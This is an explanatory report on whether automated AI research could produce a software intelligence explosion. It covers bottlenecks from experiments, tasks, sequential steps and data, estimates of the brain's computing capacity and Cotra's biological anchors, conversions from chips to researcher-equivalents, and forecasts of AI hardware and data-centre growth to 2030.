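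### Progress on a fixed stock of chips

The constant-elasticity formula describes what a company gets from its inputs at one moment. An explosion depends on what happens as software improves, so *F* has to go into the growth equation:

growth rate of A = δ · F^λ · A^(−β)

Whitfill and Wu work out when this equation leads to an explosion if the chips for experiments and the chips for AI researchers both stay fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for experiments, and an explosion requires r above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then start an explosion without help from AI. Their own estimates of σ from company data are above or below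 1 depending on how they count experiments.

These conditions are about growth that never stops accelerating, but a temporary acceleration could still be very large. For example, if r is 3 and σ is 0.9, software becomes 512 times as efficient before progress begins to slow.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the simplest alternative to a ceiling, which is to put the Cobb-Douglas version into the growth equation. Extra labour then always increases research output, but if the number of experiments is fixed, the increase may be too small to offset the rising difficulty of ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and makes experiment compute the only input. In that model, the long-run growth rate of *A* is λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute, so progress keeps slowing if the company stops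 adding chips.

This changes if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Doubling *A* then doubles both inputs, which doubles effort in the formula regardless of the elasticity σ. The condition for an explosion is therefore again r above 1. Even if labour and experiments are very poor substitutes, an explosion is still possible because both inputs grow at the same rate.

The next table compares these assumptions, with λ set to 0.6, β set to 0.5 and equal weights. In each case, AI systems do all the thinking, the stock of chips is fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

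| Assumption | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better software makes experiments cheaper too | 93% | 45 months |
| Cobb-Douglas, with a fixed number of experiments | 115% | 10 years |
| Experiments are the only input, or labour has reached its ceiling | 141% | 37 years |

Every row uses the same parameters for finding ideas, so the difference between four and 37 years comes entirely from the treatment of experiments.

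Whether AI researchers can run more experiments on the same chips depends on how large the experiments need to be. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest training run. More efficient software doesn't raise this number, because it makes the experiments and the training run more powerful by the same proportion. But if researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed ability to extrapolate gives this gain only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it for the number of useful experiments to keep rising on the same chips. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether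 experiments must grow this way.

### Dividing the chips

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. A company that automates its research therefore has to decide how to divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, the best share of chips for experiments equals their weight *a*, however efficient the software becomes. With equal weights, the company gives half its research chips to AI researchers and half to experiments. If σ is below 1, the best share for experiments rises as software lets each chip run more AI researchers. Suppose σ is 0.5, the chips start out evenly divided, and software then lets each chip run a hundred times as many researchers. The company should cut the researchers' share to about 9%. Research effort then rises 3.3-fold, compared with 2-fold if the division had stayed the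 same. If σ were 2, the company should instead give 99% of its chips to researchers.

Moving chips from running agents to running experiments therefore eases the bottleneck only once. A company that starts with half its research chips on experiments can at most double its experiment compute this way. In the earlier example of the web-text filter, experiments took over a million times as much compute as the agents' thinking, so there would be almost no chips to move.

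Buying chips works differently from improving software. If the company doubles its stock of chips and divides it in the same proportions, it doubles both labour and experiment compute, so effort doubles even when σ is very low. With λ at 0.6, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast, as in the models without experiments. But if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training run, and the company also doubles the size of that run, it gains labour but can run no more experiments than before.

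Training also competes with AI researchers and experiments for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists training compute as a possible bottleneck, and notes that slow growth in inference compute could limit how much a more capable model adds to research, if inference compute and model capability are strong complements. A full theory would let the company decide how to divide its chips among all these uses. Tadepalli leaves that to future work and models only the chips that run AI researchers.

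### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The models discussed so far assume that AI systems do all the thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider what happens when AI systems can do only part of it. They divide research into many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and combine them using a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1.

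If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks and then become ever more plentiful, the people doing the remaining tasks come to limit research output. Research speeds up once, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. Continuing automation has a stronger effect. If machines take over half the remaining tasks every year, a fixed staff has twice as many people per remaining task each year, which affects research output as if the staff were growing exponentially. When machines can do every task, people no longer limit progress, and the model can produce a singularity. With σ equal to 1, a singularity can occur even if people still do some of the tasks.

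The strictest version is Amdahl's law, from computer science. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating 90% of the work makes research 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. METR uses this rule and assumes that AI never automates all of the work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a pessimistic case in which making the automated parts 100 times as fast barely affects the overall pace. That holds if those parts are a modest share of the work. If they are half of it, research becomes only about twice as fast.

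Amdahl's law leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) lets a research organisation move its budget to the tasks that AI can't do. In his example, where σ is 0.5 and machines already account for a third of research spending, infinitely capable AI speeds up progress at most 4-fold if it takes over 25% of current human tasks, and at most 225-fold if it takes over 90%. The limit is 225-fold because the organisation can put 15 times as much labour into each remaining human task, and these tasks account for only a fifteenth of what had been holding progress back. If the organisation could only move its existing staff, the limit would still be 150-fold.

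The gap between 10 and 150 therefore comes mostly from disagreement about whether the freed researchers can speed up the remaining tasks. Ten people may be able to check experimental results ten times as fast as one person, but they probably can't make a single strategic decision ten times as fast.

Past automation gives some support to the pessimists. Jones estimates that inverting one large matrix by hand for a statistical analysis would take his entire lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example to point out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that the vast majority of such weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. Unlike a calculator, however, AI systems might take over the choice of hypothesis.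 Past automation is therefore better evidence that tasks limit one another than that AI will be unable to do the tasks earlier tools couldn't.

Both the speed and the extent of automation matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automating a task helps mainly because productivity at that task then grows at the machines' rate. Chan and colleagues draw on related models to argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if automation advances fast enough. Applying this work to an AI company requires a list of its researchers' tasks. Epoch AI made a first attempt in 2026, listing over sixty tasks and scoring each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

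Full automation would still leave some tasks that AI could do but not greatly improve. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly because physical laws limit their efficiency. When σ is below 1, growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. In AI research, that could include the wait for a training run to finish.

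### Steps that have to wait

Trammell (2026) treats waiting as a separate bottleneck in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling a robot factory's productivity means finding, installing and testing improvements, usually several times over, and extra engineers can't remove the time those steps take. Trammell therefore thinks the standard models can't be right that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, since enough researchers could then produce any amount of progress in ten minutes.

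Many of the computations in an AI training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips therefore let a company run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. AI researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's ideas and combine what they learn. Copies of the same model can share code and notes instantly, but they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

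Trammell's model adds a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once, which rises as researchers find better ways to divide and coordinate their work. If the limit rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring how far they get in a fixed time.

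This bottleneck affects how research scales with compute more directly than a low σ does. A company can overcome a shortage of experiments by buying chips, but more chips of the same speed won't shorten a sequence of experiments that each depend on the last.

### Data and feedback from the world

Research also needs information that thinking and computer experiments may not supply. AI companies can generate some of it. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding, a model can write millions of problems, attempt them and keep the correct solutions as training data. Models can also practise in simulated environments that score their actions. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, some people guess that about 20% of AI companies' compute already goes to generating data. To the extent that companies can generate the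 data they lack, a data shortage amounts to a need for more chips.

Other data come from people and take time to collect. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, told Transformer that AI research involves many skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as judging which projects are promising and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge has never been written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, it would take months to record enough data, and the first attempt to train on it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that its environments for teaching models to resist malicious instructions need expert attackers to design the tasks, and that the number available to hire is limited.

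Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply to Epoch AI, expects AI systems to avoid a data bottleneck by learning from far fewer examples. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise cites an argument that most algorithmic progress lets AI systems learn more from existing data, in which case data wouldn't become a bottleneck.

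Reed answers that efficient learning doesn't help when the data don't exist yet. No one has records of studies that researchers haven't yet run, or of how to manage an AI company successfully for decades. This objection is strongest for skills with slow feedback. For skills that matter within a few months of AI research, the company's experiments would supply feedback, and AI researchers could pool what they learn across all their copies. The amount of feedback would then depend on how many experiments the company has the chips to run, so compute would again be the bottleneck.

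## Estimates of the brain's computing capacity, and how they turn chips into researchers

Equations in which chips supply the researchers need a starting value for how many researchers a given stock of chips can replace. The oldest method treats the human brain as a computer and estimates its speed. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a chip of the same speed could in principle do one person's thinking, given the right software. Multiplying the brain's speed by the time a person spends learning also gives a first guess at the compute needed to train a human-level system. Forecasters began making such estimates decades before any AI system could do research, when there was no suitable software whose computing needs they could measure.

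### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec published one of the best-known estimates in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to reach the required power in the 2020s.

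The step from the retina to the whole brain is the weak one. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons (nerve cells) instead of by size, and got 10¹³. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), an investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, found that the scaling factor could be anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement; for example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina, and scaling these up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. But nobody has shown that the job requires networks that large, so Carlsmith gives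 these higher numbers little weight.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, that simulating what each brain region does would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He estimated 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail, multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 1,000 calculations per signal. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023. By Carlsmith's figures, $1,000 bought only about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of that amount.

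### How much of the brain matters

The estimates differ so much largely because researchers disagree about which details of the brain a computer must reproduce. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for several levels of detail separately in their 2008 roadmap for copying a brain into software, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s for one human brain |
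| --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of each small section of each neuron | 10²² |
| Chemicals in each section as well | 10²⁵ |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

The figure of 10²², for instance, comes from multiplying 10¹⁵ sections of neuron by 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second. According to AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found the three levels from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ the most plausible. These are estimates of the computing needed to copy a particular brain, which means reproducing whatever its cells do. An AI company only needs a program that gets a researcher's results, and that could take much less computing, just as doing a sum on a pocket calculator takes far less arithmetic than simulating every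 transistor inside it.

In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts tried to avoid the question of what goes on inside neurons by estimating how fast the brain moves signals around. It used a supercomputer benchmark that counts how many links in a large network a machine can follow each second. The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, which gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links a second. The best supercomputer in 2014 reached 2.3 × 10¹³, which is within that range. Supercomputers of that time did about 600 FLOP for each link they could follow. At the same ratio, the brain would do roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

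The count of links is probably more reliable than the conversion to FLOP/s. Engineers wanted the new benchmark because supercomputer makers had concentrated on fast arithmetic and neglected communication. A brain may well do less arithmetic for each signal it sends than a supercomputer does, which would make the FLOP/s figure too high.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task a person can do.

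Carlsmith put the most weight on modelling the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons each fire once every one to ten seconds, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. A simple model needs one operation to calculate the effect of each signal. He allowed up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This range also allows between 100 and a million operations a second for modelling whether each neuron fires. Many of the changes involved in learning are slower than signalling, so they may need less computing. He also expected the brain's other forms of communication, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to add little, because most are slower or less precise.

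Some researchers have imitated a single neuron with a neural network so large that imitating the whole brain this way would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which suggests that the upper end is too low. But neurons are noisy and many may do the same job, so a program might not have to model each one. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower number more convincing.

Another method, like Moravec's, starts from a task that computers already do. EfficientNet-B2, a network that recognises objects in pictures, uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people recognise about ten images a second. Matching their pace therefore takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that matching their accuracy takes a hundred times more, and that people use between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity for the task. The whole brain then needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith called his values for the accuracy factor and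 the share of visual capacity "very made-up", and other choices gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The brain's energy use gives a possible upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict limit, because the brain need not compute in steps that resemble FLOP, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

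The fourth method compares communication in the brain with communication in computers. Carlsmith relied on AI Impacts and on a rough estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and checked neither. Christiano thought the brain's communication looked no better than that of a single V100, a chip that does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in the only bridge over a river, which shows how many bricks are enough but not the fewest that would work. He also assumed software that nobody had written. Depending on its software, a chip with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might do much less than a person, or more.

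The range may be less reliable than its several methods suggest. Carlsmith thought that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates. Neuroscience also lacks a successful simulation of a small nervous system to scale up from. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. More recent progress has been in collecting data. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who updated Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, report that electrical probes can now record several thousand neurons at once, up from a few hundred. That is a tiny fraction of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons. The recordings also don't directly show which details a program can leave out, and different assumptions about this account for most of the difference between 10¹³ and 10²¹.

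### What it might take to train a human-level system

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of "training" produces general intelligence, and considered six hypotheses about how much is needed.

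| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | One brain learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
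| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra's median for this anchor was 10,000 times higher, partly because man-made machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor did as much computing as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any time.

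The neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, use the brain figure less directly. Cotra assumed that the model would need about as much computing as a brain for each "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that means three or four words. She used the usual ratio of computing to parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to work out how many parameters such a model would have, then estimated from experience with other networks how many examples it must learn from. The computing needed for each example depends on the horizon, which is how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether a change to its behaviour was an improvement. If the horizon is a day instead of a second, each example takes 86,400 times as much computing. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

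These requirements assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra combined them with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets, and got about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that these results had been close to her overall view at the time.

### Objections, and the record since 2020

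Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay, an imaginary dialogue, opens with Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky didn't believe the brain's computing capacity was much of a guide to how much an artificial system needs, because the system may work in a completely different way. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find a new approach long before the existing one succeeded by brute force.

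A post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the report as a way to set limits. It argues that if training by known methods would become affordable by some date, a better method could only bring that date forward. This defence is reasonable for anchors that assume ordinary training, but weaker for evolution, the anchor that looks most like an upper limit. Evolution needed an environment as well as brains, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* objects that simulating the environment would also take a lot of computing.

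The economist David Roodman criticised the report's "ecumenical" approach in a review summarised in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Spreading weight over anchors that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude makes the average hard to interpret. But Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that using only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

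Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but from 2020 to 2025 they became about 3 times as efficient each year. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 150. Cotra had relied mainly on a single study, which measured how much less computing it took in 2019 to match an image classifier from 2012. The computing required had halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly. Alexander explains that the old classifier was an easy target on which researchers had already made the easy gains. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed the warning. By 2022, Cotra had brought her median forecast for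 transformative AI forward to 2040.

Models trained since 2020 allow a rough check on the anchors. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, more than a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 32 years. PaLM was still far from human-level, so the plain lifetime figure was too low for the algorithms of 2022, either because the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or because people learn more efficiently than those algorithms.

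According to the figures Alexander uses, training compute has grown about 3.6-fold a year, which would bring GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to roughly 2 × 10²⁶ by 2026. A comparison with Cotra's anchors must also count better algorithms. A 2026 training run is worth about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and about 10³¹ if it improves 6-fold, the faster estimate that Chan and colleagues use. Under either estimate, the best models have passed the lifetime anchor but not the short-horizon anchor. Yet by February 2026, Alexander noted, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours. If the training horizon corresponds to the length of task a model can do, as he assumes, then Cotra's requirement for short tasks was at least ten times too high.

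These comparisons support Cotra's idea that one can measure progress in effective compute. They support the brain figure less strongly, because the horizon and the number of examples affect the requirements as much as the brain's speed does.

### Dividing chips by brains

Chips are converted into researchers by dividing their total computing speed by an estimate of the brain's. Ten million chips that each do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, do 10²² FLOP/s in total. The next table shows how many brains that would match.

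| FLOP/s per brain | Source of the figure | Brain-equivalents on ten million chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 1 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | 10 million |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's main range | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil's detailed simulation | 1,000 |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom's electrical simulation | 1 |

Within Carlsmith's main range alone, the number of researchers varies 10,000-fold. If thinking is the only input to research and λ is 0.6, the pace of progress varies 250-fold. If experiments have half the weight in the Cobb-Douglas version and their number is fixed, it varies only 16-fold. A bottleneck in experiments therefore also makes the estimate of the brain's capacity less important.

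Even the correct figure for the brain's computing capacity would show a company only what the right software could achieve. The company has to plan with the software it has, and it can measure how much compute that software needs.

### Counting tokens instead

The alternative is to compare word output instead of estimating the brain's computing capacity. Assume a model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. If a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and achieves 30% of that in practice, it performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, enough to generate about 1,500 tokens. The number of people this matches depends on the human pace used for comparison.

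| Human pace | Tokens a second | People matched by one chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average typing, 51 words a minute | 1.1 | 1,300 |
| Very fast typing, 120 words a minute | 2.7 | 560 |
| Reading, 3 to 4 words a second | 4 to 5 | about 320 |
| A day's research, if it takes a model 500,000 tokens | 17 | 86 |

The typing speeds come from research that The New York Times (2024) described. Typing speed is a poor measure of how fast people do research, because researchers spend most of their time thinking, reading and waiting. Much of what an AI system writes corresponds to that work, since its tokens include reasoning and failed attempts. Reading speed is a better guess at the pace of verbal thought, but using it still assumes that a model needs as many words as a person to reach a conclusion.

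The last row avoids this assumption by counting the tokens needed for a day's research. It uses Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens per eight-hour researcher-day. A chip running around the clock completes about 260 such days every 24 hours, so ten million chips would complete 2.6 billion. Ten million brain-equivalents working around the clock would complete 30 million, even with their chips at full speed. Counting tokens therefore gives an estimate of research labour almost ninety times as high for the same hardware.

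This is because a researcher measured in tokens needs very little computing. Seventeen tokens a second at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP each come to about 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. Perhaps most of the brain's capacity goes to seeing, moving and other work that a language model doesn't need to do. Or perhaps 500,000 tokens from such a model contain much less thought than a person's working day. The slow pace of human output doesn't show which explanation is right. Scientific American reports that the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found that human cognition ran at only about 5 to 20 bits a second in studies spanning nearly a century. At 10 bits a second, a brain with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do 10¹⁴ operations for every bit, and nobody knows how many of those are necessary.

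The 30% utilisation is also generous for many kinds of work. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token typically uses about 100 billion parameters, and the chip must fetch all of them from memory each time it writes a token. If each parameter takes one byte and the memory delivers 3 trillion bytes a second, the chip can do this about thirty times a second. Running only one AI researcher, it writes 30 tokens a second and uses 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity. To reach 1,500 tokens a second, it must run fifty researchers at once, so that each fetched parameter helps to write fifty tokens. Fewer researchers fit on a chip when they work with long documents, because it must also keep data about those documents in memory. The chip may also sit idle while researchers wait for an experiment to finish. At 3% utilisation, ten million chips would complete 260 million researcher-days a day instead of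 2.6 billion.

Neither conversion measures research quality. Dividing by the brain's speed assumes that the software is as good as a person's, and counting tokens assumes that a model's 500,000 tokens equal a researcher's day of work. A weak model and a strong one can write equally fast, so both would get the same token-based count. If only one in a hundred of the model's days produced an idea as good as a person's, the 2.6 billion would shrink to 26 million, close to the count based on the brain. The company would also have to find the good ideas among the rest, which might take more experiments than it has chips to run.

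## Estimates of how much hardware can be built

The world already has more than the ten million chips in the last examples. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines these H100-equivalents by peak speed in 8-bit operations, which are less precise but faster than 16-bit ones. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, and a newer Google chip that does 2.3 times as many counts as 2.3 H100s.

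Installation takes months, so probably only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents of this stock were running at the end of 2025. Each company had only a fraction of that capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) together had 20–30%. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further during that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

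### Data centres, money and delays

The largest AI data centre by power is New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee draws slightly less power than New Carlisle but has more computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single site was 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has since doubled every seven months. Sites now under construction would raise it to 3.7 million by January 2028, slowing growth to one doubling about every ten months.

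Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this construction. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion for the whole year, though not all of it in AI. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity to it late.

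Large data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). New power lines can take several times as long. Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it shipped for Google between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects a shortage until at least the end of 2027. The agency's report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concludes that such bottlenecks make the fastest near-term growth less likely.

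### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
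| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 4 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays between chips | Too little time to process the data in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last constraint is also that some steps have to wait for others. Training updates a model's parameters after each batch of data before starting the next, and within a batch, the chips holding different parts of the model need time to pass results to one another. Larger models usually have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size a training run can't finish in a few months.

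*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

So far, power and chip supply are consistent with the forecasts. The largest site planned for 2028 will draw about 2.3 gigawatts, well within the range forecast for 2030. Chip supply is growing at least as fast as the study's forecast requires. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. The forecast for data is harder to judge, partly because developers now generate so much of their own. No known training run is large enough to test the forecast for delays.

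Training runs are much smaller than the hardware would allow. If Colossus 2 achieved 30% of its peak speed for 100 days, it would do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run Epoch AI knows of used only about 5 × 10²⁶. Companies evidently also use their chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments. Training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to get from the largest known run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. A 100-day run of that size would occupy 39 million H100-equivalents, almost eight times as many as at the largest site planned for 2030. A company would therefore have to link many sites or train for much longer.

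### Why growth may slow before 2030

OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year while the world's has grown threefold, so OpenAI's share of the total has risen. It can't keep gaining share at this rate for long. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing at OpenAI's rate. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would then need the world's AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

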